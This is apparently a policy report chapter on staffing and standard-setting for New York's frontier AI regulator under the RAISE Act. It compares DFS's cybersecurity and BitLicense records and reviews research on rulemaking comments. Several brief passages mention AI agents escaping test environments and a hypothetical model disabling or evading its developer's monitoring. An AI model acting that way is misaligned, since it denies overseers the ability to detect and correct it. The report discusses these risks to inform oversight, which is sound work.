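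Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, head of research at Columbia University, are the center's interim co-directors. Its planned subjects include autonomous agents, hardware security, biosecurity and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification). Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports that Morrisett also wants the center to work out how best to evaluate companies' safeguards. Another example in the article, research on how to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, would be directly useful to DIGIT.

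The center starts with $55 million. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the state is investing $25 million. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) announced the funding in January. Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, described the state's share as a capital investment, which would normally mean buildings and equipment. But *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* called it a research investment and mentioned further state support for operating costs.

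$55 million would not pay 80 full-time scientists for long. Spread over five years, it comes to about $137,500 a year per scientist, including equipment and all other expenses. The scientists will stay at their home institutions, so many will presumably do this work alongside their existing jobs. The center also plans to train AI safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Some of them might eventually work for DIGIT, though probably not in time for a 2028 deadline.

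Hell Gate reported that the center's researchers will assess developers' safety frameworks after the Act takes effect in January. The researchers could compare every company's danger thresholds, point out which ones are too vague to test, and explain which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. If DIGIT later wrote a minimum standard, it could use that work to justify the standard in its impact statements and in court.

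The center will have difficulty getting the most important information. Its researchers can read a published framework, except for the parts the developer has redacted, and they can test any model the public can use. But they would need the developer's permission to test a model before its release or a version without safeguards, and the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it.

More computing power would not let the center run the leading closed models, because those run only on computers that their developers or cloud partners control. The center will use Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing initiative, and its researchers could run open-weight models there because anyone can download them. They could then remove the safeguards and see what the models can do. This would help them estimate how much danger a new closed model adds to what is already available.

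DIGIT may not be allowed to show the center the confidential reports it receives. The Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to "other governmental entities". A center based at Binghamton, a state university, may qualify, but the interim directors come from Cornell and Columbia, which are private. DIGIT might be able to hire individual researchers as consultants and authorize them to read the reports. Legislators could settle the question by naming the center in the Act and setting rules for confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

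### How other governments staff this work

Several governments have larger technical teams than DIGIT. The figures for the other bodies in this table are from 2024 and 2025, so their sizes may have changed.

| Body | Size | What it can demand from developers |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | One announced full-time hire, plus other DFS staff (2026) | Registration, incident reports and summaries of internal risk |
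| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | Nothing, because developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Nothing, because developers cooperate voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many of whom work on other subjects (2025) | Documents and access to models |

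The British institute shows that a government can quickly build a strong team inside an existing department. The United Kingdom started it in 2023 with £100 million and the prime minister's support. Within about two years it had more than 100 technical staff, including people from leading AI companies, and paid them well above normal civil service rates. DFS could imitate this without becoming an AI agency, but it would need permission to hire and pay differently.

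The British institute does not write or enforce rules, however. Developers may be more willing to give it early access because it can't penalize them for what it finds. DIGIT would have to get similar information while working alongside an attorney general who can sue. It might have more success if an agreement protected developers who honestly shared early test results with the research center, but too much protection would make the law harder to enforce.

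The British and American bodies can also get help from national security agencies on subjects like nuclear weapons, where the most relevant knowledge is classified. A state agency would usually have to rely on public information or persuade the federal government to help.

The EU AI Office has a job closer to DIGIT's, since it supervises developers and can enforce the law. Its staff includes lawyers and economists as well as technology specialists, and its work extends well beyond catastrophic risk. New York would not need as large an office, because the RAISE Act covers fewer subjects. But DIGIT probably could not set demanding technical standards with only a handful of people, even if it borrowed most of the standards from Europe.

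### Sharing reports with other states

Narayan argues that, because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, New York could share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, without passing a new law. DIGIT's existing power to share reports with other governmental entities appears to cover this.

New York could give other states an earlier warning of critical safety incidents. It requires developers to report them within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, as the sponsors noted in the New York State Senate's announcement. If a developer took the full time allowed in both states, New York could warn California 12 days before the developer did. States without a frontier AI law might otherwise receive no report.

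In return, DIGIT might get help interpreting the reports it receives. Suppose New York gets a report that a model has disabled its developer's monitoring, and an engineer in another state's government recognizes the technique from an attack on a hospital. Together they might see that other developers' monitoring has the same weakness. But if every state has only lawyers reading the reports, sharing them will not improve the technical analysis much.

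Sharing reports with other states could also compromise confidentiality. New York's public records law exempts the reports, but that exemption doesn't apply in other states. A journalist might be able to obtain a report from a state that had no similar exemption. DIGIT would need to check each state's law before sending anything sensitive, and to check that a platform designed for financial records was secure enough for a description of how an AI model had evaded its controls.

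### A specialist agency, or outside experts?

Some of DIGIT's problems might be easier to solve in a separate AI agency. The superintendent of DFS is responsible for banks and insurers with nearly $10 trillion in assets. If a large insurer were about to fail, the superintendent would probably have to put off work on AI. The head of an AI agency would have fewer competing priorities and could be a technical expert. Asrow's earlier jobs, by contrast, were at the Federal Reserve and at an organization that promotes consumers' financial health, according to Insurance Journal. Researchers might also prefer to work for someone who understands their field.

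A new agency would need its own lawyers, offices, budget staff and procedures before it could do much. DFS can provide all of these now. A separate agency for perhaps ten companies might also struggle to keep good staff busy between major decisions. The legislature could move DIGIT out of DFS later if its work outgrew the department.

Outside experts could supply much of the missing knowledge. DIGIT could draw on the research center and hire consultants to review particular tests. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would go further and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Using outside experts would probably be quicker than hiring every kind of specialist, and DIGIT would not need a full-time virologist if it had only a few biological tests to review each year.

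DFS found that the consulting firm Deloitte had removed a recommendation about detecting money laundering from a report on the bank Standard Chartered, mainly because the bank, which was paying for the report, objected. In 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no new consulting work at DFS-supervised institutions for a year. DFS could investigate because it had power over the bank and knew enough about banking to see why the missing recommendation mattered. DIGIT currently lacks comparable power over AI developers and may not know enough about AI.

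DIGIT would therefore need some technical staff of its own, even if outsiders did most of the testing, to choose the experts, ask them the right questions and decide what to do when they disagree. Expert advice won't settle how much risk is "unreasonable", so DIGIT would have to decide that itself and defend the decision in court.

A new agency does not seem necessary to provide the technical capacity. A staff of perhaps five to ten technical employees, led by a chief scientist who reports directly to DIGIT's director, could make good use of the research center and other evaluators. If legislators reintroduce the minimum-standards bill, giving DIGIT the right to examine developers and arrange tests of their models could make more difference than moving it to another agency.

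With the staff it seems to have now, DIGIT could reasonably draft standards for weight security, record-keeping and who must approve a release. It should not yet decide on its own how capable a model must be at biology before a developer needs stronger safeguards.

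## What does the regulator's record with technology rules show?

DFS has twice written detailed rules for a fast-moving technical field. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation applies to banks, insurers and other firms that it already supervised. Its 2015 virtual currency regulation, usually called the BitLicense, brought a new industry under its supervision. Several other regulators copied the cybersecurity regulation. The BitLicense is more controversial, and for years DFS had too few staff to run it well.

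### The cybersecurity regulation

The cybersecurity regulation, Part 500 of the state's financial services rules, took effect on March 1, 2017. Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500 and Final 23 NYCRR* (2017) shows that DFS relied for its authority on six sections of the Financial Services Law, which mostly set out the superintendent's general powers. The legislature had not passed a statute telling DFS to write the regulation.

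DFS had a much better claim to regulate cybersecurity than DIGIT would have to set AI standards under its general rulemaking power, so this is a weak precedent for DIGIT. A bank or insurer cannot operate in New York without DFS's authorization, DFS is responsible for keeping it sound, and a bad enough cyberattack could ruin it. The RAISE Act does not give DIGIT a similar general responsibility for the safety of AI developers.

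DFS described its aim in terms that would suit an AI rule too. "Certain regulatory minimum standards are warranted, while not being overly prescriptive", it wrote in the introduction, which Barclay Damon's *New York State Department of Financial Services Finalizes Cybersecurity Regulations* (2017) quotes. The current version, in NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), requires most companies to:

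- assess their own cybersecurity risks and base a written security program on the assessment;
- appoint a chief information security officer, who reports to the board at least once a year;
- limit each employee's access to what the job requires;
- test their defenses, train their staff and practice responding to an attack;
- tell DFS about serious incidents within 72 hours, and about any ransom payment within 24 hours;
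- certify each year that they materially complied, or admit that they did not and explain how they will fix it.

The chief executive and the security officer must both sign the annual statement. The company must keep the supporting records for five years and show them to DFS on request. The largest companies must also arrange independent audits, though they can use their own auditors if those auditors are free from management's influence.

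In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a management-based rule with some prescribed measures added. DIGIT could probably require a similar signed annual statement under its existing power to demand reports. An executive who had to sign one might question more closely whether the company had followed its framework.

### Softer in 2017, stricter in 2023

DFS's first proposal, in September 2016, was stricter than the rule it adopted. Hogan Lovells' *Text Comparison* compares that proposal with a December 2016 revision, and the 2023 amendment shows what DFS changed later.

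| Subject | September 2016 proposal | Rule adopted in 2017 | 2023 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data sent over outside networks | Required, with alternatives allowed for one year | Alternatives allowed indefinitely if the security officer approves | Required, with no alternatives |
| Simulated attacks on the company's systems | Every year | Every year, unless the company monitors its systems continuously | Every year |
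| Risk assessment | Every year | Periodically | Every year, and after major changes |
| Scans for weaknesses | Every quarter | Twice a year, unless the company monitors its systems continuously | As often as the risk assessment calls for |
| Partial exemption for small firms | Only if the firm is small by three measures | If the firm is small by any one of three measures | The same test with higher limits, but exempt firms have more duties |

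The September 2016 proposal would have let companies use alternatives to encrypting data in transit only until January 2018. The amended rule allowed those alternatives until November 2024. If the original requirement was sensible, companies had almost seven extra years to send customers' data with weaker protection.

DFS might answer that the requirement became sensible only later. NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), a set of training slides, explains that by 2023 attacks had become easier to carry out and more expensive to clean up after, and that companies could buy better protection at a reasonable price. DFS also made changes rather than simply returning to its first proposal. It let more small firms qualify for the partial exemption but required those firms to train their staff and add a second check at login.

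Either way, DFS did strengthen its rule without needing a new statute, which is one of the main arguments for delegation. It was not quick, though. DFS posted a first draft of the amendment in July 2022, considered more than 1,200 comments on three versions and adopted the final text on November 1, 2023. The new duties then started in stages:

| Date | New duties |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Broader incident reports and notice of ransom payments |
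| April 2024 | Yearly risk assessments and simulated attacks, audits for the largest companies |
| November 2024 | Encryption, oversight by the board, recovery plans |
| May 2025 | Automated scans, tighter limits on access |
| November 2025 | Multi-factor authentication for nearly all access, a full inventory of systems |

Multi-factor authentication means proving one's identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code from a device. DFS published guidance on it in December 2021, but the broadest requirement took effect 40 months after its first draft.

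The regulation has influenced rules outside New York. DFS says the Federal Trade Commission based its data security rule for non-bank lenders and similar firms on the regulation, and that the national associations of state insurance and bank regulators did the same with their model laws. That suggests other regulators found DFS's approach workable, but they may have copied it before anyone knew whether it prevented breaches.

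### Enforcement, and whether breaches fell

DFS was slow to enforce the regulation at first. The earliest settlement listed in its *Cybersecurity Resource Center* is from March 2021, four years after the regulation took effect.

The regulator's best-known cases concern car insurers whose websites gave drivers instant quotes. Thieves used weaknesses in the websites to steal driver's license numbers. In November 2024 GEICO and Travelers agreed to pay a total of $11.3 million, including $9.75 million from GEICO. The thieves had taken the details of more than 120,000 New Yorkers and used some of those details to make false unemployment claims, according to Orrick's *NYDFS secures $11.3M in penalties from auto insurers for data breaches* (2024).

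In October 2025, eight more car insurers agreed to pay over $19 million for similar failures. Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025) lists the amounts, including $3 million from Hartford and $2.775 million from Farmers. Farmers and Infinity had also reported their breaches late, according to PYMNTS's *New York DFS Reaches Settlements with 8 Auto Insurance Companies*.

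These sums are small for large insurers, but GEICO's payment was nearly ten times the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation. DFS can bring and settle cybersecurity cases itself, although it worked with the attorney general on the GEICO and Travelers cases. DIGIT would have to rely on the attorney general to penalize a developer for breaking its own framework.

There is no good evidence on whether the regulation reduced breaches. In December 2018, Maria Vullo, then the head of DFS, told companies that DFS had received about 1,000 notices of cybersecurity events and had seen fewer reportable events as more businesses adopted multi-factor authentication (Vullo 2018, *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*). She gave no figures for the decline. The duty to report was less than two years old, so DFS had no comparable count from before the regulation.

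A researcher could compare breaches at firms that DFS regulates with breaches at similar firms elsewhere. This would be difficult because many of the other firms now have to follow rules modeled on New York's. Rules also differ on which incidents firms must report, and stricter reporting rules can make breaches look more common.

### The BitLicense

DFS began studying virtual currency in 2013, when few governments had any rules for it. According to Davis Polk's *New York's Final "BitLicense" Rule*, DFS published a first proposal in July 2014, a second in February 2015, and the final version that June. DFS again relied on general powers, because no New York statute dealt specifically with virtual currency businesses. Ten years later, a bill in the New York State Senate proposed adding similar requirements to the Financial Services Law.

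The rule requires a company to get a license before it stores, transmits, issues or trades virtual currency for New Yorkers. Merchants who accept virtual currency for ordinary purchases don't need one, and neither do their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *New York State Releases Final BitLicense Regulation* compares the oversight to that of banks or securities dealers. A licensed company must hold enough capital, protect customers' assets, keep detailed records and accept examinations. According to Morgan Lewis' *BitLicense New York Issues Licensing and Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currencies* (2015), it must also appoint a compliance officer and have policies against fraud and money laundering.

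DFS made several concessions after the first proposal. It clarified that writing and distributing software did not by itself require a license, and it added a conditional license for firms that could not yet meet every requirement. The final version let companies make routine software updates without DFS's approval, but they still needed approval for a new product or a material change to an existing one.

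Even so, licenses were slow to arrive. CoinDesk's *Mga Tatanggap ng BitLicense* (2020), a Filipino-language list of the recipients, gives these dates for the first four:

| Company | License granted | Months after the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | September 2015 | 3 |
| XRP II (Ripple) | June 2016 | 12 |
| Coinbase | January 2017 | 19 |
| bitFlyer | November 2017 | 29 |

By June 2020 DFS had approved 25 companies, six of which had trust company charters instead of BitLicenses. That year it began letting new firms start with a conditional license if they worked with an existing licensee. By January 2024 it regulated 32 virtual currency companies, according to CoinGeek's *BitLicense oversight criticized in New York comptroller report*.

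The same article puts the legal fees for getting a license in 2019 at around $100,000. That would have been a minor expense for Coinbase but a serious one for a company with five employees, especially if it then had to wait a year or more for an answer.

### Did it drive firms away or keep weak ones out?

Several virtual currency companies stopped serving New Yorkers in the summer of 2015, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex and the currency-swapping service ShapeShift. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) that many start-ups avoided the state. Critics see this as proof that the rule reduced jobs in New York and gave residents less choice. Supporters argue that it kept out companies that could not look after their customers' money.

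The companies that left partly support both views. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoins from Bitfinex in August 2016, roughly a year after it left New York. But Kraken, which also left, became one of the largest American exchanges, so New Yorkers seem to have lost access to at least one company that was good enough to last.

The supporters' best evidence is probably the failure of FTX in November 2022. Its American exchange had no BitLicense and did not accept New York customers, so the license requirement very likely kept some New Yorkers from losing money.

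A license was a much weaker sign of quality than the supporters' argument implies, however. DFS imposed no penalties on virtual currency companies until 2022, seven years after the final rule, and it then found serious problems at some of the best-known licensees:

- Coinbase agreed in January 2023 to a $100 million settlement over failures in its compliance program.
- Genesis Global Trading agreed in January 2024 to pay $8 million and give up its license.
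- Block, formerly Square, paid $40 million in April 2025 over weak controls against money laundering in its Cash App.
- Paxos agreed in August 2025 to a $48.5 million settlement over similar failures linked to its partnership with the exchange Binance. That included $22 million to improve its own compliance.

These cases can also support either view. DFS could punish the companies because it had licensed them and could examine their records. But it had also approved them, and it reached its settlement with Coinbase six years after granting the license.

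DFS continues to attract applicants. It licensed MoonPay and Bullish in 2025, then Strike and Galaxy Digital in 2026, according to a Chambers article. The article calls the BitLicense a mark of distinction that helps companies do business elsewhere. The firm that wrote it advises financial companies on regulation, so it has some interest in the value of a license. Still, the new applications suggest that companies with enough money can tolerate the requirements.

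Neither side can prove its case from this evidence. Nobody has a reliable count of the companies that never applied, and some of those would have failed anyway. A fair test would also need to compare New Yorkers' losses, including those on platforms that served them illegally, with the losses of similar customers in other states.

### What the auditors found

In January 2024 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DFS's work on the BitLicense. Accounting Today's *NY comptroller criticizes regulator's crypto oversight prowess* reported that he found only "limited assurance" that DFS was doing the job adequately. In one case, DFS granted a license four years after the applicant had submitted its assessment of money laundering risks, by which time the company might have changed a great deal.

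According to CoinGeek, two of the eight applicants in the auditors' sample had not fully completed the fingerprinting that DFS uses for background checks. DFS was supposed to examine each licensee's finances every two years, but the average gap between examinations was three years. Some licensees had not filed the required financial reports, and some had not followed the cybersecurity regulation.

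DFS replied that the problems predated its current leadership and that it had dealt with them. The auditors partly disagreed, writing that several issues "have not been remediated", according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024).

Adrienne Harris, who became head of DFS in 2021, told legislators that she had found a department with too little money, low morale, high turnover and backlogs throughout (Harris, 2024, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*). The virtual currency unit had only "a handful of employees" when she arrived and grew to more than 60. Harris had a reason to make her predecessors look bad, since she was taking credit for the improvement, but the auditors' findings support her on the delays.

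Funding was part of the problem, because DFS could charge banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them but could not charge BitLicense holders until the 2022 state budget allowed it. DFS adopted the regulation setting those charges in April 2023, according to MLex's *NY DFS adopts virtual currency assessment regulation* (2023), nearly eight years after the final BitLicense rule. The RAISE Act avoids this mistake by charging large developers from the start.

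Developers also don't need DIGIT's approval to release a model, so the Act creates no queue for licenses. If DIGIT were understaffed, developers could keep releasing models, so they would have less reason to complain than the virtual currency companies did. DIGIT might fall behind on reading incident reports or updating its standards without the public noticing for years.

### How far the two rules carry over to AI

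The cybersecurity regulation is a good model for part of an AI standard. The BitLicense is a better guide to how DFS would cope with the rest, because DFS had to learn about an unfamiliar industry while regulating it.

| | Cybersecurity regulation | BitLicense | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did DFS already have authority over the firms? | Yes | Over few of them | Only since the RAISE Act, and without licensing or inspections |
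| Did accepted technical standards exist? | Yes | For general financial controls, but hardly any for virtual currency itself | For computer security, but few for dangerous capabilities |
| How many firms does it cover? | Thousands | 32 in January 2024 | Perhaps ten |
| Can DFS see the harm and learn from it? | Yes, from frequent breaches | Partly, from thefts and failures | Mostly from near misses |

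DFS could add cybersecurity to examinations it already conducted, and Vullo reported in 2018 that its examiners were covering the subject in all regular examinations. DIGIT has no examinations to add AI to. In this respect it is in an even weaker position than DFS was with virtual currency, since the BitLicense at least gave DFS the right to inspect the companies it licensed.

AI developers are much less likely than virtual currency start-ups to leave the state. A $100,000 expense is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year, but 0.02% for one that earns $500 million. A large developer that left would also have to stop offering its models to New York's banks, law firms and media companies. Some developers might delay a product in New York if a standard were very demanding, but the start-ups' departures in 2015 are poor evidence that AI developers would leave altogether.

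**Technical standards.** When DFS wrote the cybersecurity regulation, security experts already agreed that companies should encrypt sensitive data and test their defenses. The resource center lists several widely used frameworks for assessing risk, including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and DFS lets each company choose. DIGIT could write rules for protecting model weights in much the same way. But experts have no comparable set of accepted practices for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

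DFS had a similar problem in deciding which virtual currencies were safe enough for licensees to offer, since new ones appeared constantly. In 2023 it required each company's board to approve a policy for adding and removing currencies, and required companies to submit their removal policies to DFS for approval. DIGIT could require a developer's board to approve its danger thresholds, which might at least make directors think about them. But DIGIT could not reject bad thresholds, as DFS can reject a bad removal policy, unless the legislature gave it that power.

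**Number of firms.** DFS received about 1,000 notices in less than two years, enough to notice patterns such as how often employees gave their passwords to someone posing as a customer. DIGIT may receive too few reports to find such patterns. But it would have more time for each developer, and a technical employee could get to know every company's tests well. This isn't guaranteed, since the BitLicense audit showed that DFS fell behind on examinations even with only a few dozen virtual currency companies to supervise.

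**Learning from harm.** In January 2021 DFS learned that criminals were stealing data through car insurers' quoting websites and warned several insurers, including GEICO and Travelers, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures*. GEICO had two breaches that month and reported one of them to DFS. DFS issued more alerts about quoting websites in February and March. DFS could use one company's breach to protect others within weeks, though the penalties took almost four years.

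DIGIT could do the same with near misses. If a developer reported that its model had got around a monitoring system, DIGIT could warn other developers that used a similar system. But a stolen license number usually causes damage that someone eventually notices, while a developer might never detect a model that had evaded its controls. DFS could also start with a lenient cybersecurity rule and tighten it after thousands of small failures. DIGIT would need to set some standards without that experience, because the first failure of some safeguards might cause mass deaths.

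## Who would be consulted, and does consultation change rules?

DIGIT would have few past failures to learn from, so its first standards would depend heavily on what other people told it. The minimum-standards bill names six groups DIGIT must consult while drafting, and SAPA would then let anyone comment on the proposal. Research on federal rules suggests that comments do change rules, but that the companies a rule covers usually get more of what they want than anyone else. Those companies also do much of their persuading before the public sees a proposal.

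### What "solicit feedback" requires

The New York State Senate's text of the bill directs DIGIT to "solicit feedback" from academia, the Empire AI research institute, the attorney general, members of civil society, frontier model developers and foundation model developers. DIGIT only has to ask for feedback, and the bill does not specify how many people in each group it must ask, how long they should have to answer, or whether DIGIT must publish their answers. DIGIT could probably comply by emailing a few questions to someone in each group. It could also give developers much more time to answer than universities.

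SAPA's comment period is more demanding because an agency must publish its reasons for rejecting any significant alternative that a commenter suggests. Section 202, as published by the New York State Senate, allows someone to ask a court to overturn a rule because the agency skipped this step, although "substantial compliance" is enough. Legislators' comments count as public comments, so a senator who disliked DIGIT's draft could also demand a published answer.

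Suppose a university team thinks outside experts should get 1,000 hours with each new model, and DIGIT prefers 500. DIGIT does not have to reply if the team suggests this only while DIGIT is drafting the rule, but if the team repeats the suggestion in the comment period, DIGIT has to explain in public why it chose the lower figure. Any group that DIGIT consults early would be wise to resubmit its suggestions as formal comments.

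There may also be a public hearing, though the bill doesn't call for one. According to FindLaw's *SAP § 202-f. Public hearings*, DFS is one of a handful of agencies that must in some cases hold hearings on proposed rules when people request them.

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act exempts the Empire AI institute, so the institute would be advising on rules that don't apply to it. That gives it less reason than a developer to argue for weak standards, but also no experience of complying with them. The attorney general's advice might be useful because her office would have to prove violations in court. Her office could tell DIGIT whether a prosecutor could prove something like "substantial help" with a weapon.

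The list leaves out hospitals, banks and other businesses that use the models, as well as emergency services. DIGIT could still ask them.

### Who comments, and who gets their way

Federal law gives people a right to take part in rulemaking but no right to influence it, according to *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019). *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes that agencies made to more than 30 federal rules between 1994 and 2001. Business comments had an important influence on the final rules, but other comments did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

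Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 rules on toxic air pollution from the first drafts to the years after adoption. Like AI standards, these rules are technical and expensive for a few industries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had logged many of its early conversations, so the researchers could count contacts that are usually missing from the public record.

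| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of those to strengthen one.

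These figures don't prove that the changes were bad. Wagner and colleagues could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed about how to classify a change. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to give some ground. Some of the weakening was presumably correct, because companies know things about their factories that officials don't. One EPA official said the agency sought industry's help early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". DIGIT would need AI developers' help for much the same reason.

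*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a financial regulator. It examines 25 corporate governance rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finished between 2007 and 2023, along with 6,621 distinct comment letters on them. The SEC cites particular letters when it explains its final rules, so the researchers could see whose arguments it was discussing when it made a change. The agency cited 61% of the letters from public companies and 7% of those from individuals.

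Individuals' letters were mostly short and contained little evidence, which explains part of the gap. But academics wrote the longest letters, and the SEC still cited public companies more often and made more of the changes those companies wanted. This remained true after Du and colleagues controlled for the length and sophistication of the letters. They suspect that the SEC paid more attention to companies that could afford to sue it. I would treat the size of the effect with some caution, since there were only 49 important changes across all the rules, and a citation doesn't prove that a letter caused a change.

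They also found that when the SEC made a change favoring managers and cited a company's letter in support, that company's shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market in the three days around the announcement. Investors apparently thought the company's managers had lobbied for something that would hurt it. Similarly, an AI developer's lobbyists may not represent the views of its safety researchers, so DIGIT should ask to speak to the people who run the tests.

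Other studies give outsiders more reason to take part. *When Will They Listen?* found that federal agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact, though requests to clarify wording succeeded more often than requests to change policy. Yackee describes a study of 36 transportation rules in which business influenced some rules but did not dominate. State and local officials also commented, and may have offered a different view of the facts. In New York, the attorney general and university researchers could do the same if they know enough about the technology to contradict a developer.

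Yackee also cites evidence from one state that the most successful groups were those with the resources to both send formal comments and talk to officials privately. A nonprofit with one policy employee can write a comment, but it will struggle to match a developer's lawyers and engineers through a year of drafting.

DFS made its first cybersecurity proposal more lenient after companies commented, which fits the pattern in these studies. The minimum-standards bill would help a little by making DIGIT approach academics and civil society at the stage when almost nobody but industry was present in the EPA cases. The bill would help more if it also required DIGIT to publish a list of its meetings and a summary of what each group asked for.

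### Do large numbers of comments matter?

Groups without much technical expertise often try to show public support by getting many people to send the same letter. Organizations ran more than 1,000 of these campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA cited these letters less often than other comments, and its final rules generally did not include the changes they requested. Public interest organizations run most of these campaigns, so they are probably hurt more than companies when agencies give little weight to the number of letters.

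Agencies have a legal reason to respond this way. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that federal law does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. Under SAPA, New York agencies must similarly analyze the issues and alternatives that commenters raise, with no mention of the number of comments. DIGIT would therefore need to give only one answer to ten thousand copies of a letter saying that AI is dangerous. A single two-page letter showing that developers could easily cheat on a proposed test might also need an answer, and would be much harder to dismiss.

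Comment counts can be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the main federal comment website could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had about 164,000.

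New York's attorney general uncovered a far larger deception in 2021. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021). beSpacific's *Fake Comments* describes one submitted in the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

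Broadband for America, an industry coalition, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments the FCC received on net neutrality. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the coalition's contractors were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards to comment, but made up the responses and signed them with real consumers' names. The New York attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student on the other side apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments.

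The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, because the FCC's majority already wanted to repeal the rules. But they made it very hard to tell from the comments what the public thought.

AI makes this kind of fraud easier, although the evidence so far is unclear. Government Technology reported that in 2025 an air quality regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments against a proposal through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. CiviClick's chief executive later told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in that campaign. Canary Media also describes a campaign against air quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, run by a different firm that advertises AI. Ten people said they had never sent the comments that carried their names, but nobody has shown that AI wrote those comments either.

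AI can help honest commenters too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 1159* (June 2026), its analysis of a California bill on AI and transparency in government, that AI has made it easier for individuals to draft comments. A nurse who worries about biological weapons but has never read a regulation could use a chatbot to work out which clause to object to.

For DIGIT, the greater danger may be comments that look different. Suppose an opponent used AI to write 500 plausible technical objections and sent each under a different name. SAPA would require DIGIT to analyze every issue they raised, and its proposal would expire after a year if it had not finished. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies use AI themselves to group comments by issue and flag near-duplicates. That would save DIGIT a lot of reading, but an employee with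 technical knowledge would still have to decide which objections were right.

### How Europe drafted its code

The best precedent for consultation on AI safety standards is the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission opened the process on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on them, and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

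The Commission invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage and had helped them weaken the Code. The groups also complained that other participants often had to post questions on an online platform and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

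The Commission justified the workshops by saying that developers would have to apply the Code, and it promised to share minutes with all participants. Sharing minutes is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't remove the developers' advantage. If a developer claims in a workshop that a particular test would be impractical, someone who only reads the minutes cannot challenge the claim when it is made.

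The most disputed change was to the list of risks every company must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it to a separate list of risks for companies to consider, leaving four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protections for fundamental rights and democracy optional. The final version kept the same four compulsory risks but also told companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when looking for other risks.

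It is hard to know how far the developers caused the change. They had argued for a narrower list, but there was also a legal argument for narrowing it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate, so discrimination arguably falls outside that definition. The developers also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final Code, saying it went beyond the Act.

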